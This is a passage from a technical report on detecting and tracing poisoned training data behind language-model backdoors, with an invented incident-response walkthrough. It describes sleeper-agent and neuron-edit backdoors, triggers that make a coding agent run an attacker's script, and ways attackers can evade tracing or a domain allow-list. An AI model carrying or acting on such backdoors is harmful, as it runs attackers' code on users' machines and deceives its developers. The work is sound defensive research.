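| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The lowest-probability-token test gave almost identical results. Both tests were close to chance for a text that appeared once and nearly perfect for one that appeared 64 times.

How well membership inference works on poison depends on how the attacker wrote it. Graf and colleagues' short product comments each appeared thousands of times, so even a loss test should detect them right after pretraining. Hu and colleagues' declarations varied widely, so a test on any one of them would probably perform near chance, though the model could still have learned the link common to all of them.

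A text's position in training also affects whether it can be detected. In *Hubble*'s 1-billion-parameter models, texts that appeared only in the first quarter of pretraining left no measurable memory in the final model. Hayes and colleagues found that texts were easier to detect if they appeared late in training, were longer, or had distinctive vocabulary. A negative result is therefore particularly weak evidence that a short, plain comment was absent from the training data, if it may have appeared early in training.

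Testing many texts together makes membership inference more reliable. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey, describes work that combined weak signals from many passages to decide whether a model had trained on a whole document or dataset. Suppose a test has an AUC of 0.55 on single pages. If the scores are normally distributed, members and non-members differ on average by 0.18 standard deviations. The mean of 250 independent scores varies about 16 times less than a single score, so the same difference becomes 2.8 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 400 tries.

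An investigator could use membership inference to test all the pages of a suspected campaign as a group, provided that a large set of equally unusual pages that the model never saw is available for comparison. Even if the group as a whole tests positive, some of its pages might not have been in the training data. Near copies would also add less evidence than the same number of independent pages, because their scores are related.

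### Why fine-tuning data is easier to detect

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining corpora, and developers often train on them several times. Hayes and colleagues measured how repetition affects membership inference. Their attack on a 140-million-parameter model trained on about 524,000 texts had an AUC of 0.60 after one pass, 0.86 after two and 0.94 after three. By the thirteenth pass, it was almost perfect.

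Recent attacks on fine-tuned models are therefore far more successful, and they compare the fine-tuned model with its base model rather than with many reference models. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, look only at the places where the fine-tuned model's top guess for the next token is wrong. They measure how much fine-tuning raised or lowered the log-probability of the correct token at each place, then divide the total of the increases by the total of the decreases. Training on a text tends to raise the probability of its tokens even where the model still guesses wrong.

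In a test on GPT-2 (124 million parameters) after three passes over 10,000 short Wikipedia texts, the attack had an AUC of 0.98. It caught 66.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 14.0% at 0.1%. The results depend heavily on the fine-tuning method. On news articles, the attack caught 82.6% of members at the 1% rate when training updated all the parameters, but only 1.5% when the developer used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead. For Llama-2-7B, the figures were 99.0% and 17.6%, respectively.

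Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, slide short windows over the text and count each window as one vote on whether fine-tuning lowered the loss there. This limits the effect of a few specialist terms whose loss falls sharply whether or not the text was in the training set. Across eleven datasets, the attack averaged an AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the best earlier attack, and at a 1% false-positive rate it detected 14.6% of members, up from 5.2%. A learned attack can also carry over to new material. Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, trained a classifier on fine-tuned models and ordinary prose, and it reached an AUC of 0.865 on code.

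Fine-tuning doesn't always make data easier to detect. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) reports weaker signals for the fine-tuning data of image classifiers, which it attributes to smaller learning rates. Membership inference probably succeeds on fine-tuned language models mostly because the datasets are small and training passes over them repeatedly.

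These attacks also don't transfer directly to poison in pretraining data. The poison affects both the base model and the fine-tuned model, so its effect largely cancels out, as it does when an investigator compares their weights. The investigator would need a base model pretrained without the poison, which outsiders generally can't get.

### Pretraining data after later training

In *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data*, Abascal, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether a fine-tuned model still reveals what was in its pretraining data. They took Transformer-XL, a 283-million-parameter language model pretrained on a public set of Wikipedia articles, and fine-tuned it to sort texts into 14 topics. They updated only the last third of its parameters, in one pass over 10,000 examples.

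The attacker in this experiment could see only the classifier's topic probabilities, not the probability of any text. The team fine-tuned 64 similar models and recorded the topic probabilities they gave to passages from inside and outside the pretraining set. A second classifier used these labelled patterns to judge whether a passage had been in the pretraining set. It reached an AUC of 0.67 and caught 8.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1% and 3.4% at 0.1%. When the fine-tuning task was sorting questions from Yahoo Answers, which resemble the pretraining data less, the AUC fell to 0.59.

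So some trace of pretraining membership survived even in a model that no longer produced text, but the fine-tuning was light compared with the post-training of a chat model. Heavier fine-tuning weakened the attack in the team's experiments with images. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack identified 41.5% of members when fine-tuning changed only the final layer, and 20.6% when it changed 96% of the parameters.

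The OLMo 2 experiment by Banaei and colleagues is closer to the setting of a modern chat model, and most of the signal survived a full post-training recipe. However, their documents entered training during midtraining, and neither experiment used poisoned documents.

Reinforcement learning (RL) may make membership inference particularly difficult. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) put benchmark questions with worked answers into the supervised fine-tuning data of models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Several membership tests detected the questions at first. After a short period of RL, the log-probabilities for seen and unseen questions moved closer together and detection became harder, but the models kept much of their unfair advantage on the benchmark. The team traced the harder detection to a step in many RL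 algorithms that limits how far each update can go. Training on the model's own correct answers without that step did not hide the evidence in the same way.

A behaviour can persist after RL even when the evidence that its source was in the training data does not, so if a page fails a membership test after RL, the investigator can't conclude that the page had no part in the backdoor. These tests may also miss text used in RL itself. Dai and colleagues found that RL on a set of questions could change a model's behaviour on them without improving membership tests based on the probability of the reference solutions.

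### A test prepared in advance

A data owner who plans ahead can get much stronger evidence. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, describe how an owner can mark a dataset before publishing it, so that any model pretrained on it learns a secret response to a secret prompt. Neither the prompt nor the response appears in the dataset. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a prompt of random tokens, and draw the response at random from the model's vocabulary.
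2. Using a model of one's own, calculate the gradient that would teach it the response to that prompt. Then search for other texts whose training gradients point in nearly the same direction.
3. Scatter these texts through the dataset and publish it.
4. Later, give a suspect model the secret prompt. For each token of the response, check whether it is among the model's ℓ most likely next tokens.

The texts found in step 2 look like strings of unrelated words. Their gradients resemble the secret's, so each training step on one of them moves the model slightly towards the secret response.

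The false-positive probability follows from the random draw. If a model never trained on the dataset, its predictions have no connection with the response. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, each response token then has a chance of ℓ/*V* of being among the top ℓ. For a response of *n* tokens, the chance of at least *t* matches is

*p* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) (ℓ/*V*)^*k* (1 − ℓ/*V*)^(*n*−*k*), summed from *k* = *t* to *n*

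Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* tokens. Bouaziz and colleagues used a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, so if ℓ is 20, each token has about a 0.04% chance of matching by luck. For a five-token response, the chance of matching two or more tokens by luck is less than two in a million, and the chance of matching all five is about one in 10¹⁷.

The method was tested on models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, pretrained for the study on 5 or 10 billion tokens. In the largest model, four secrets with five-token responses gave *p* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁵⁵, although planted texts made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. For comparison, the lowest-probability-token test gave *p* = 0.025 on 1,000 ordinary training samples.

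A data owner who added a randomly drawn string to their documents before training knows the odds of a chance match, so they need neither reference models nor a comparison set of texts the model was not trained on. An investigation that starts from a user's complaint has no such random draw. The investigator finds the trigger by trying many inputs, so a striking result partly reflects how many were tried. The attacker also chose the payload for its effect, not at random, and a model might produce a common shell command without having been trained on any poison.

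If an archived poison page contains text that the attacker drew at random, as in the gibberish attack, the investigator could generate 9,999 other random strings in the same way and compare the model's loss on all of them. If the model had never seen the page, the real string would have the lowest loss only one time in 10,000. The test would work only if the investigator could reproduce how the attacker drew the tokens. The model may also have seen each string just once, so the signal from one page could be too weak, and the investigator might have to combine results from many pages. No one appears to have tried this on a poisoned model.

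The prepared test requires the owner to know the suspect model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and roughly how the model is built. A standard quality filter classed every planted text as low quality, so a careful developer could remove these texts before training. Bouaziz and colleagues leave the effect of post-training to future work, so it is unknown whether the secret would still be detectable in a finished chat model.

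Even a certain membership inference result would not identify the source of the poison. Suppose a web forum had marked its posts with a secret, and an attacker had posted poison there. Detecting the secret in the model would show that the developer trained on the forum's data. But the developer's filters could have removed the attacker's post, and the poison could have come from somewhere else.

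## False positives at web scale and tests by removal

Text search, attribution and membership inference can all give the company with the gibberish problem a list of suspect pages. Some of those pages will be clean, and in a web corpus nearly all of them may be. The company therefore has to estimate how many false alarms the list contains, then test whether the gibberish stops when it trains a model without the suspect pages.

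### Poison among a billion documents

Precision depends on how rare the poison is:

precision = (recall × poison) / (recall × poison + false-positive rate × innocent)

Suppose 250 of the company's billion documents are poisoned, and a method flags all 250 but also 0.1% of the clean documents. That makes about a million false positives, so precision is 250 / 1,000,250, or about 0.025%. Someone reading the flagged documents in random order would read about 4,000 for each poisoned document they found.

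For half the flagged documents to be poison, the method could flag only 250 innocent ones, a false-positive rate of about 2.5 in ten million. Confirming a rate that low would require testing the method on about 12 million innocent documents without a single false alarm. This is because a method that flags none of *n* innocent documents could still plausibly have a true rate as high as 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

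A first search that takes little compute helps because it discards most of the clean documents. If it keeps all 250 poison documents in a candidate set of 100,000, the same 0.1% rate produces only about 100 false positives.

| Documents scored | False-positive rate | Innocent documents flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole corpus (1 billion) | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 0.025% |
| Whole corpus (1 billion) | 0.000025% | 250 | 50% |
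| Candidate set (100,000) | 0.1% | 100 | 71% |
| Candidate set (100,000) | 8% | 8,000 | 3% |

The last row may be closer to reality, because a search keeps the clean documents that most resemble the poison. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned code-completion models on 80,000 clean Python files and 20 poisoned ones, with no later training. Their tool, CodeTracer, selects the 500 files with code most similar to the bad completion, then uses another language model to judge each one. In a test with a simple backdoor, it found 99% of the poison and wrongly flagged 40 clean files. Those 40 were 0.05% of all the clean files, but about 8% of the 480 or so that the language model judged. About a third of the flagged files were poisoned.

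Overall accuracy, the share of files a method classifies correctly, is misleading here. In the same test, a method that missed 86% of the poisoned files was 99.96% accurate, compared with 99.95% for CodeTracer. The weaker method scored higher because it flagged fewer clean files.

### Why AUC hides the problem

AUC has a similar weakness. 1 − AUC is the average share of clean documents that score above a poison document. In a corpus of a billion documents, even an AUC of 0.999 means that a poison document ranks below a million clean ones on average.

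Two methods with the same AUC can also differ enormously in usefulness. Suppose one method ranks 125 of the 250 poison documents above every innocent page and scatters the rest at random. Another ranks all 250 just below the top quarter of the innocent pages. Both have an AUC of 0.75, but an investigator using the first method would find poison immediately, while one using the second would have to read 250 million innocent pages first.

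Precision among the top results is more informative, but it applies only to the share of poison in the test. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, 250 of the 5,000 fine-tuning examples were poison, and the best method had a precision of 99.7% among its top 250 results. On average, fewer than one of those results was innocent, a false-positive rate of about 0.016%. If that rate held for a billion web documents, of which 250 were still poison, there would be about 160,000 false alarms and precision would fall to 0.16%.

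### When two methods agree

An investigator can remove false alarms by keeping only the documents that two methods both flag, but this helps much less when the methods make the same errors. Suppose each method finds all the poison and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If their errors are independent, both will flag only one clean document in a million. That leaves 1,000 false alarms in the company's corpus and raises precision to 20%. If one method also flags half of the other's false alarms, 500,000 remain and precision is only 0.05%.

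Attribution methods that use the same kind of information are likely to share errors. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* compares 12 methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal activity, embeddings and shared words. The models had up to 8 billion parameters and one stage of fine-tuning on clean data. The study tested how well one method's scores predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Predictions were consistently more than 75% accurate only between methods from the same family. Between families, accuracy exceeded 65% only when one method used shared words and the other used embeddings.

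Agreement between an influence function and a simpler gradient method is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than two, and BM25 would be a better check on either. But BM25's low overall agreement with gradient methods doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent among the highest-scoring documents. For example, both could flag an innocent manual that quotes a suspicious command. The investigator can check for this by running both methods on documents known to be innocent and counting how many they both flag.

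To filter documents for a method that takes a lot of compute, the study recommends using a method from the same family that takes less. This conflicts with the need for independent evidence, because a filter should keep the documents the later method would rank highly, whereas a method used to check the results should make different mistakes.

### Poison Forensics

Scores alone can't show that a document caused the behaviour, so some methods build a removal test into the search. Shan and colleagues developed Poison Forensics for classifiers that give a wrong answer to an attacker's input. The investigator needs the model, all its training data and one such input. The method works as follows:

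1. For each training example, estimate how the model's parameters would change if the model forgot it. The method calculates the gradient that would push the model's answer to the example towards equal probabilities for every class, as if it had learned nothing from it.
2. Use these gradients to sort the examples into two clusters with similar effects on the model.
3. Untrain a cluster. This means fine-tuning the model to give equal probabilities on that cluster while keeping its correct answers on all the other training data.
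4. Give the untrained model the attacker's input again. If the wrong answer is at least as likely as before, discard the cluster as innocent.
5. Split the remaining examples again, and repeat until no more clusters can be discarded. The examples left over are the suspects.

In one image test, the original model's loss on the attacker's chosen answer was 0.09, a probability of about 91%. Untraining an innocent cluster lowered the loss to 0.02 (98%), and untraining a poisoned one raised it to 6.91 (0.1%). The attack grew slightly stronger without the innocent cluster because poison then made up more of the remaining data.

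Shan and colleagues tested nine combinations of attack and dataset, covering image classification, face recognition and malware detection. The training sets ranged from 762 examples to 2.6 million. Precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8% in every case. A trace took between two minutes and three and a half hours. By comparison, an influence function had precision and recall below 69% on one of the smaller image tasks.

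The team also tried four ways an attacker might evade the method: making poison resemble clean data, adding extra examples to blur the boundary between the two, splitting the poison into separate groups, and combining two attacks in one input. Most of these attempts lowered the method's scores by only a few percentage points, and the stronger ones also weakened the attack. For example, in a face-recognition test, the extra examples reduced precision from 99.8% to 94.1% but also reduced the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 21%.

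### What changes for a language model

Poison Forensics did much worse on Gao and colleagues' code models, missing between 17% and 89% of the poisoned files, depending on the attack. Gao and colleagues attribute this to poisoned code looking too much like clean code to form a separate cluster. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, also found that the method struggled with unbalanced training data, where some classes have many more examples than others. Web text is extremely unbalanced in its subjects and languages.

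Clustering would be even harder because the poisoned documents are so rare. In Shan and colleagues' image tests with triggers, 10% of the training data was poison, compared with 0.000025% of the company's corpus. The first split would probably separate English from Chinese, or code from prose, rather than poisoned from clean documents. Even if each round discarded half the corpus, getting from a billion documents to 250 would take about 22 rounds.

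Untraining also carries over less naturally from classifiers to text. Equal probabilities for every class become equal probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, so untraining half the web would push the model towards producing random tokens. A model damaged this way might stop running the attacker's command because it could no longer write commands. If the payload is gibberish, the damage could look like the payload. The investigator would have to check that the model still performed well on ordinary prompts, and perhaps choose a less disruptive target than equal probabilities.

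When a model has had later training, the company must choose whether to untrain the finished chat model, which means also preserving everything it learned in post-training, or the pretrained model, which means repeating post-training before each test. Halving a candidate set of 100,000 documents would take about nine rounds, which is more manageable. None of the experiments described here tested Poison Forensics on pretraining data or with a later training stage.

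### Retraining without the suspects

Retraining is a more faithful test than untraining because the new model is never trained on the suspect documents. The three main ways to retrain require very different amounts of compute.

**Full retraining** repeats training from the beginning without the suspected documents. It requires no assumption about when the model learned the backdoor, but each run would cost around $2.75 million for a model like the largest Olmo 3.

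**Retraining from a checkpoint** starts from the last checkpoint before the model saw any suspect document. If all the suspects fell in the last tenth of pretraining, the company could skip the first 90%. But if 250 suspects were spread evenly, the first would appear about 0.4% of the way through, and starting from the checkpoint would save almost no compute. The checkpoint must include the optimizer's state, and the company needs to continue the original learning-rate schedule and data order. This test can miss the effect of early poisoned documents that the company failed to identify, because they may already have affected the checkpoint.

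**Small proxy models** take much less computing to train. At an estimated six operations per parameter per token, training a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes about 1/9,000 of the computing needed to train a 32-billion-parameter model on 5.9 trillion. The company could train many proxies on a sample of its corpus, with and without the suspected documents. Sindlinger and colleagues used such comparisons to establish which sentences small models had learned a fact or a grammatical pattern from.

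If the company trains a proxy model on a 1% sample of its corpus, it should still include all the suspect documents. The number of poison documents matters more than their share of the corpus, so sampling alone would probably remove the backdoor if it kept only two or three of the 250. Hu and colleagues' backdoors were sometimes weaker and sometimes stronger in smaller models, so a proxy can also miss or exaggerate a real effect.

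### Controls and repeated runs

Whichever way the company retrains, it should repeat the full post-training on each new model, because a backdoor may barely show before SFT.

The company also needs a control run that removes the same number of innocent documents. Any change to the data can alter a training run, and the control shows how much the behaviour varies for reasons unrelated to the suspect documents. The innocent documents should match the suspects in length, type of website and position in the data order. If the trigger is an ordinary string such as "anthropic", they should also contain it. Otherwise, the backdoor might weaken because the model saw the word less often, and the company would wrongly conclude that removing the poison had weakened it.

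Shan and colleagues used this kind of comparison to test whether the poison images their method missed were important. Removing the missed images reduced the attack success rate by 0.08%, while removing the same number of random poison images reduced it by 1.02%, so the missed images had evidently contributed little to the attack.

Retraining one model without the suspected documents is rarely enough. Hu and colleagues' success rates varied so much between random seeds that a single low result could be ordinary variation.

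Suppose a developer trains three models without the suspects and three controls, each with a different random seed. If the suspects have no effect, the three models without them will still have the three lowest success rates one time in 20. With four of each, this happens one time in 70. Fully retraining three of each would cost about $16.5 million at Olmo 3's price, so the developer may prefer to run the repetitions on proxies and use one or two full runs to confirm the result.

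### Why suspects have to go together

Testing suspects one at a time can clear every one of them, because the remaining poison will probably still teach the model the backdoor.

Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, prove a version of this for training data from several contributors. Let *L*_c(θ) be a model's average loss on clean data and *L*_p(θ) its average loss on poison. If a share *a* of the training data is clean, the total loss is

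*L*(θ) = *a* *L*_c(θ) + (1 − *a*) *L*_p(θ)

Suppose the model is flexible enough for some parameters to minimise both losses at once. This is plausible for a backdoor because clean inputs don't contain the trigger, so the two kinds of data never give different answers for the same input. Those parameters then minimise the total for any *a* between 0 and 1. Removing one of two poisoned datasets changes *a* but not the best parameters, so retraining leaves the backdoor in place unless both are removed.

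The proof assumes that training finds the best possible parameters, however little poison there is. Real training has a limited number of steps, and a very small amount of poison may not be enough to create the backdoor. Removing part of the poison has little effect until the remainder falls below some threshold, which the company won't know in advance. If 500 poison documents are present and 250 are enough, the company could remove either half and the backdoor would survive.

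Approximate untraining behaves differently, because it teaches the model to answer the suspect examples differently instead of just leaving them out. In a simplified analysis by Rose and colleagues, suppose a trigger appears only in poison, and the model gives the attacker's answer with probability *p*. If an investigator untrains a share *r* of the poison in a classifier with *C* classes, the probability becomes

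*p* + *r* (1/*C* − *p*)

With ten classes, *p* = 1 and *r* = ¼, the probability after untraining is 0.775. In the idealised proof, retraining without the same quarter would leave it at 1. Untraining can therefore reveal one of several redundant groups that retraining would miss, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the group had never been in the corpus.

Traceback by untraining is also easier to fool. Rose and colleagues designed image attacks specifically to confuse it, and these made its rankings of contributors much worse. A method based on gradient similarity still ranked the malicious contributors near the top.

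A sensible first step is to remove all the credible suspect documents together. If the behaviour disappears, the company can put groups of them back to see which ones restore it. This tests whether a group is sufficient to cause the backdoor, so other poison can't hide its effect.

### Reading the result

If the gibberish survives in models retrained without the suspect documents, the remaining data and training process are enough to produce it. The suspect documents could still be poisoned. The company may have missed other poison that teaches the same link, or the behaviour may come from the SFT data. Adding the suspect documents to a clean corpus and training a proxy model on it can help distinguish these possibilities.

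| Behaviour after removing the suspects | Behaviour after adding them to clean data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | Appears | The suspects caused it |
| Continues | Appears | The suspects can cause it, but so can something else in training |
| Stops | Does not appear | The suspects work only with other documents, or the proxy is too different |
| Continues | Does not appear | The test gives no evidence against the suspects |

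Clarke and colleagues' number lists are an example of the third row. Adding only the lists for Michael to other data would have made them look harmless.

A positive result doesn't show that every document in the removed group is poisoned. If the company removed 250 poison documents and 100 innocent ones, the gibberish would stop just as it would if only the poison had been removed. Testing smaller groups could clear some of the innocent documents, but removing a small group of real poison may also have no visible effect. A positive result also doesn't rule out leftover poison in the corpus.

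If the company has only untrained the model, it should be more cautious in interpreting the result. The payload could disappear because untraining suppressed it, then return after a little more training, or it could survive because the untraining was too weak. Untraining matched innocent documents in the same way would show how much of the change comes from the procedure, but only retraining shows what the model would have learned without the suspect documents.

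### Tracing poison to a source

An attacker who plants hundreds of documents may post several of them on the same website, from the same account or within a few days of each other. Grouping documents by these features lets the investigator combine weak evidence.

Suppose the company's billion pages come from 20 million sites with 50 pages each, and a method wrongly flags 0.1% of clean pages. If the errors are independent, a clean site has about a two-in-a-billion chance of having at least five flagged pages. The expected number of false alarms across all 20 million sites is then about 0.04, compared with a million for individual pages. A site with 50 poison pages would have 10 flagged even if the method found only a fifth of them.

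Real errors aren't independent, because pages on the same site share a subject, a layout and often an author. A harmless site about shell scripting could have dozens of flagged pages. Larger sites are also more likely to produce a few high scores. The investigator should therefore compare each site with innocent ones of similar size and subject.

Researchers have studied a related problem in collaborative learning, where several parties contribute data or model updates to train one model. In federated learning, each participant trains on its own data and sends only the resulting parameter changes to a central server. Jia and colleagues trace an attack to participants by scoring how much each one's updates pushed the model towards the wrong answer. For participant *i*, the score is

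*s_i* = −Σ η_t ∇ℓ_t · *g_i*,t

Here *g_i*,t is the participant's update at checkpoint *t*, η_t is the learning rate, and ∇ℓ_t is the gradient of the loss on the attacker's input, with the attacker's answer as the target. An update that makes this answer more likely increases the score.

Innocent participants can also have high scores. For instance, if an attack makes a model call other images "cat", a participant with thousands of genuine cat pictures will also push the model towards that answer. Jia and colleagues therefore calculate a second score using an input without the attack, paired with the same answer. The participant with the cat pictures scores highly on both, while an attacker scores highly only on the first. In tests with 100 participants, 20 of them malicious, the method accurately identified the attackers on four image datasets and one set of tweets.

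The company could use the same idea to distinguish a website that teaches the model the trigger from one that only teaches it shell commands. It would compare each site's influence on the model's responses to prompts with the trigger and to prompts with a neutral string.

Rose and colleagues score each data contributor by how similar the gradients of its examples are to the gradient of the bad behaviour. Averaging over all of a contributor's examples would dilute a small amount of poison, so they average only the highest scores, such as the top 32. Someone tracing poison in web data might do the same for a large forum with a few poisoned comments.

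Their results also show how an attacker can benefit from spreading poison across several contributors. In tests with ten contributors to an image classifier, they set the threshold so that about 0.1% of innocent contributors would exceed it. For a conventional attack with a visible trigger, the method identified 99.8% of malicious contributors when one of the ten was malicious and 95.5% when four were. For an attack that barely altered the images, it identified half of the malicious contributors when there was one and none when there were four.

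Both studies had a fixed list of contributors and knew which data or updates came from each. A web corpus has millions of sources, so a 0.1% false-positive rate per website would wrongly flag 20,000 of the company's 20 million sites. Grouping documents by website may also be the wrong approach. Planted comments like those Graf and colleagues studied could appear once on each of hundreds of unrelated sites, so the investigator would have to group them by account, linked address or wording. A recent change of owner could help identify poison on lapsed domains, and the account and time of each edit could help identify it on Wikipedia. The developer can use these clues only if it kept the relevant metadata when it converted the pages to text.

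Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could frame an innocent data provider. They recommend reliable records of where data came from and human review before anyone assigns blame. A website that hosted poison may also be a victim, for example if someone posted a malicious comment under one of its articles.

Grouping can improve a removal test even if nobody identifies the attacker. If the company found 60% of the poison pages on five small sites, removing those sites entirely would also remove the pages it missed. The control runs should then remove five innocent sites of similar size and subject, because whole sites contain much more ordinary text than the suspect pages alone.

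## Tracing in incident response

Incident response means limiting the damage from a fault or an attack, finding the cause and repairing the system. The company with the gibberish problem could need two months to retrain without the suspect pages, and people are using its assistant now. In the invented incident below, the company also sells a coding agent that it fine-tuned from the same pretrained model and that can run commands on customers' machines.

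### Reproducing the behaviour

On the first morning, a customer sends in the log file that made the assistant answer in gibberish. Staff need the whole prompt, including any instructions the application added, along with the model version and sampling settings. They then run the prompt on a copy of the model outside the live service. If the copy answers normally, the fault may lie in the software that serves the model rather than in a training document. Here the copy also produces gibberish, and staff delete parts of the log until they find the odd string that triggers it.

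The company should next check that the deployed weights are the ones its training run produced. It can do this by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from a file that change if anyone alters it. If the hashes differ, someone may have edited the model after training. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a way to turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. The technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining, according to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). A backdoor made this way does not come from poisoned documents, so searching the corpus would not reveal its source. Microsoft also found that frontier AI agents can identify such edits, which would help a company that has no trusted hash to compare.

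Datasets and model checkpoints from outside sources can also introduce a backdoor during post-training. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, discuss how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. The company in the example wrote its own fine-tuning conversations, but it should still list every dataset and checkpoint that came from someone else. An ordinary security scan won't establish that they are safe. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) notes that established tools can inspect software for malicious code, but training data and weights can carry subtle statistical changes that are harder to spot.

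### Containing the deployed models

The company can strip the string from incoming prompts within hours without knowing where it came from, but the filter will miss variants. Rolling back to an older version of the assistant helps only if that version came from a different pretraining run, since any model fine-tuned from the same base may have the same backdoor.

The coding agent is the more urgent problem, even though nobody has complained about it. Whoever poisoned the corpus might have planted a second trigger with a worse payload. The company should restrict the agent before knowing whether it has a backdoor like those Hu and colleagues planted. It could run the agent in an isolated environment, allow connections only to approved servers, and ask the user before running any downloaded script. In Hu and colleagues' attack, the command fetches a script from the attacker's server, so the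 connection rule would block it even if the trigger remained unknown. An attacker could get around that rule by hosting the script on an approved site, such as a popular code repository, and users often approve requests without reading them.

Tracing can help with containment if the corpus already has a search index. Searching for the trigger string then takes seconds, and any poisoned pages it finds may contain other triggers or server addresses that the company can block too. The company can block these without first proving they are harmful, because blocking a harmless string causes little disruption. It should keep the trigger confidential until every product has the filter, since anyone who learns the trigger can use it.

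### Preserving the evidence

Before repairing anything, the company should save a copy of the deployed weights and the relevant logs, and suspend any automatic deletion of old checkpoints and crawl files. For high-risk AI systems in the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act forbids a provider from altering the system during an investigation in a way that may affect later evaluation of the causes, unless it has first informed the authorities.

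Which methods the company can use later depends on what it recorded during training.

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Hash of each stored document | Checking that the corpus has not changed since training, and finding exact copies in other corpora |
| Web address, crawl date and raw page | Linking a text to a site and a time |
| Filtering, deduplication and rewriting decisions | Establishing whether a page reached the model, in how many copies, and in what form |
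| Data order | Listing the documents the model saw between two checkpoints |
| Checkpoints, some with the optimizer's state | Dating the behaviour, scoring documents, and retraining from partway through |
| Post-training sets, including answers sampled during RL | Testing whether a later stage introduced the behaviour |

Most of the records kept for tracing are small. Hashes for a billion documents take up 32 gigabytes at 32 bytes each, and a list of the documents' order in training needs about 8 more. Checkpoints are much larger. A full checkpoint of a 32-billion-parameter model needs 384 gigabytes if the optimizer keeps two running averages per parameter and every number takes four bytes. A developer might keep only the parameters for most checkpoints and the full state for a few.

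Hashes have limits as evidence. Changing a single space changes the hash, so hashes can't find near copies, and the company needs separate hashes for the raw page and the cleaned text. An employee who can replace a document may also be able to replace its hash, unless the company stores the hashes where the people who manage the corpus can't edit them. Matching hashes also don't prove that the training run used those documents, though repeating selected training steps can test that.

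A suspect page that looks harmless in a browser may still have been poisoned when the company crawled it. The page may have changed since then, or the server may send crawlers a different version from the one it sends browsers. Conversely, a page that contains the trigger today may be a news story about the attack, published after the crawl. The company should save a copy of any live page before asking the site to take it down.

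Finding a document also doesn't identify its author. The attacker may have used a stolen account or bought the domain from an innocent owner. Many websites also copy text from others automatically, so the earliest copy in the company's crawl may not be the earliest on the web. To work out who posted the document, the company would need login records from the website or payment records from the domain's seller, and getting these usually takes their cooperation or a court order. If the payload contains the address of an attacker's server, the server's hosting records may be a better lead than the page, but the gibberish in this incident contains no such address.

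### Reporting to the authorities

None of the three main laws on reporting AI incidents treats poisoned training data as reportable in itself. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a "critical safety incident" in the same four ways, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the first law, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the bill that amended the second:

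- Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
- Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

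A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

The gibberish fits none of the four cases. The discovery of a backdoor that had hurt nobody wouldn't fit the first three, but the fourth requires no injury. It might cover a payload that made an agent hide its actions from the developer's monitoring, if the added risk was large enough. The case that covers "modification" of the weights requires death or injury, and it is debatable whether poisoning counts as modification, because the attacker only publishes text and the developer's own training changes the parameters. If a backdoored agent ran an attacker's code on thousands of machines and caused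 over $1 billion in damage, the second case would probably apply, regardless of how the backdoor got into the model.

Both laws cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took an estimated 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 1% of that threshold. California encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with smaller models.

Where a duty to report does apply, the deadline will usually come before tracing is finished. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both states require the developer to tell an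 appropriate authority within 24 hours. The standard report gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Developers can amend the report later, so they don't need to have found the poisoned documents before filing it. Tracing could still matter in a later dispute, because the New York law leaves large developers free to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

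The EU's AI Act has two separate duties. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, a class that includes safety components of medical devices but not ordinary chat assistants. The law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked 30* that a serious incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes. The Act lists these as:

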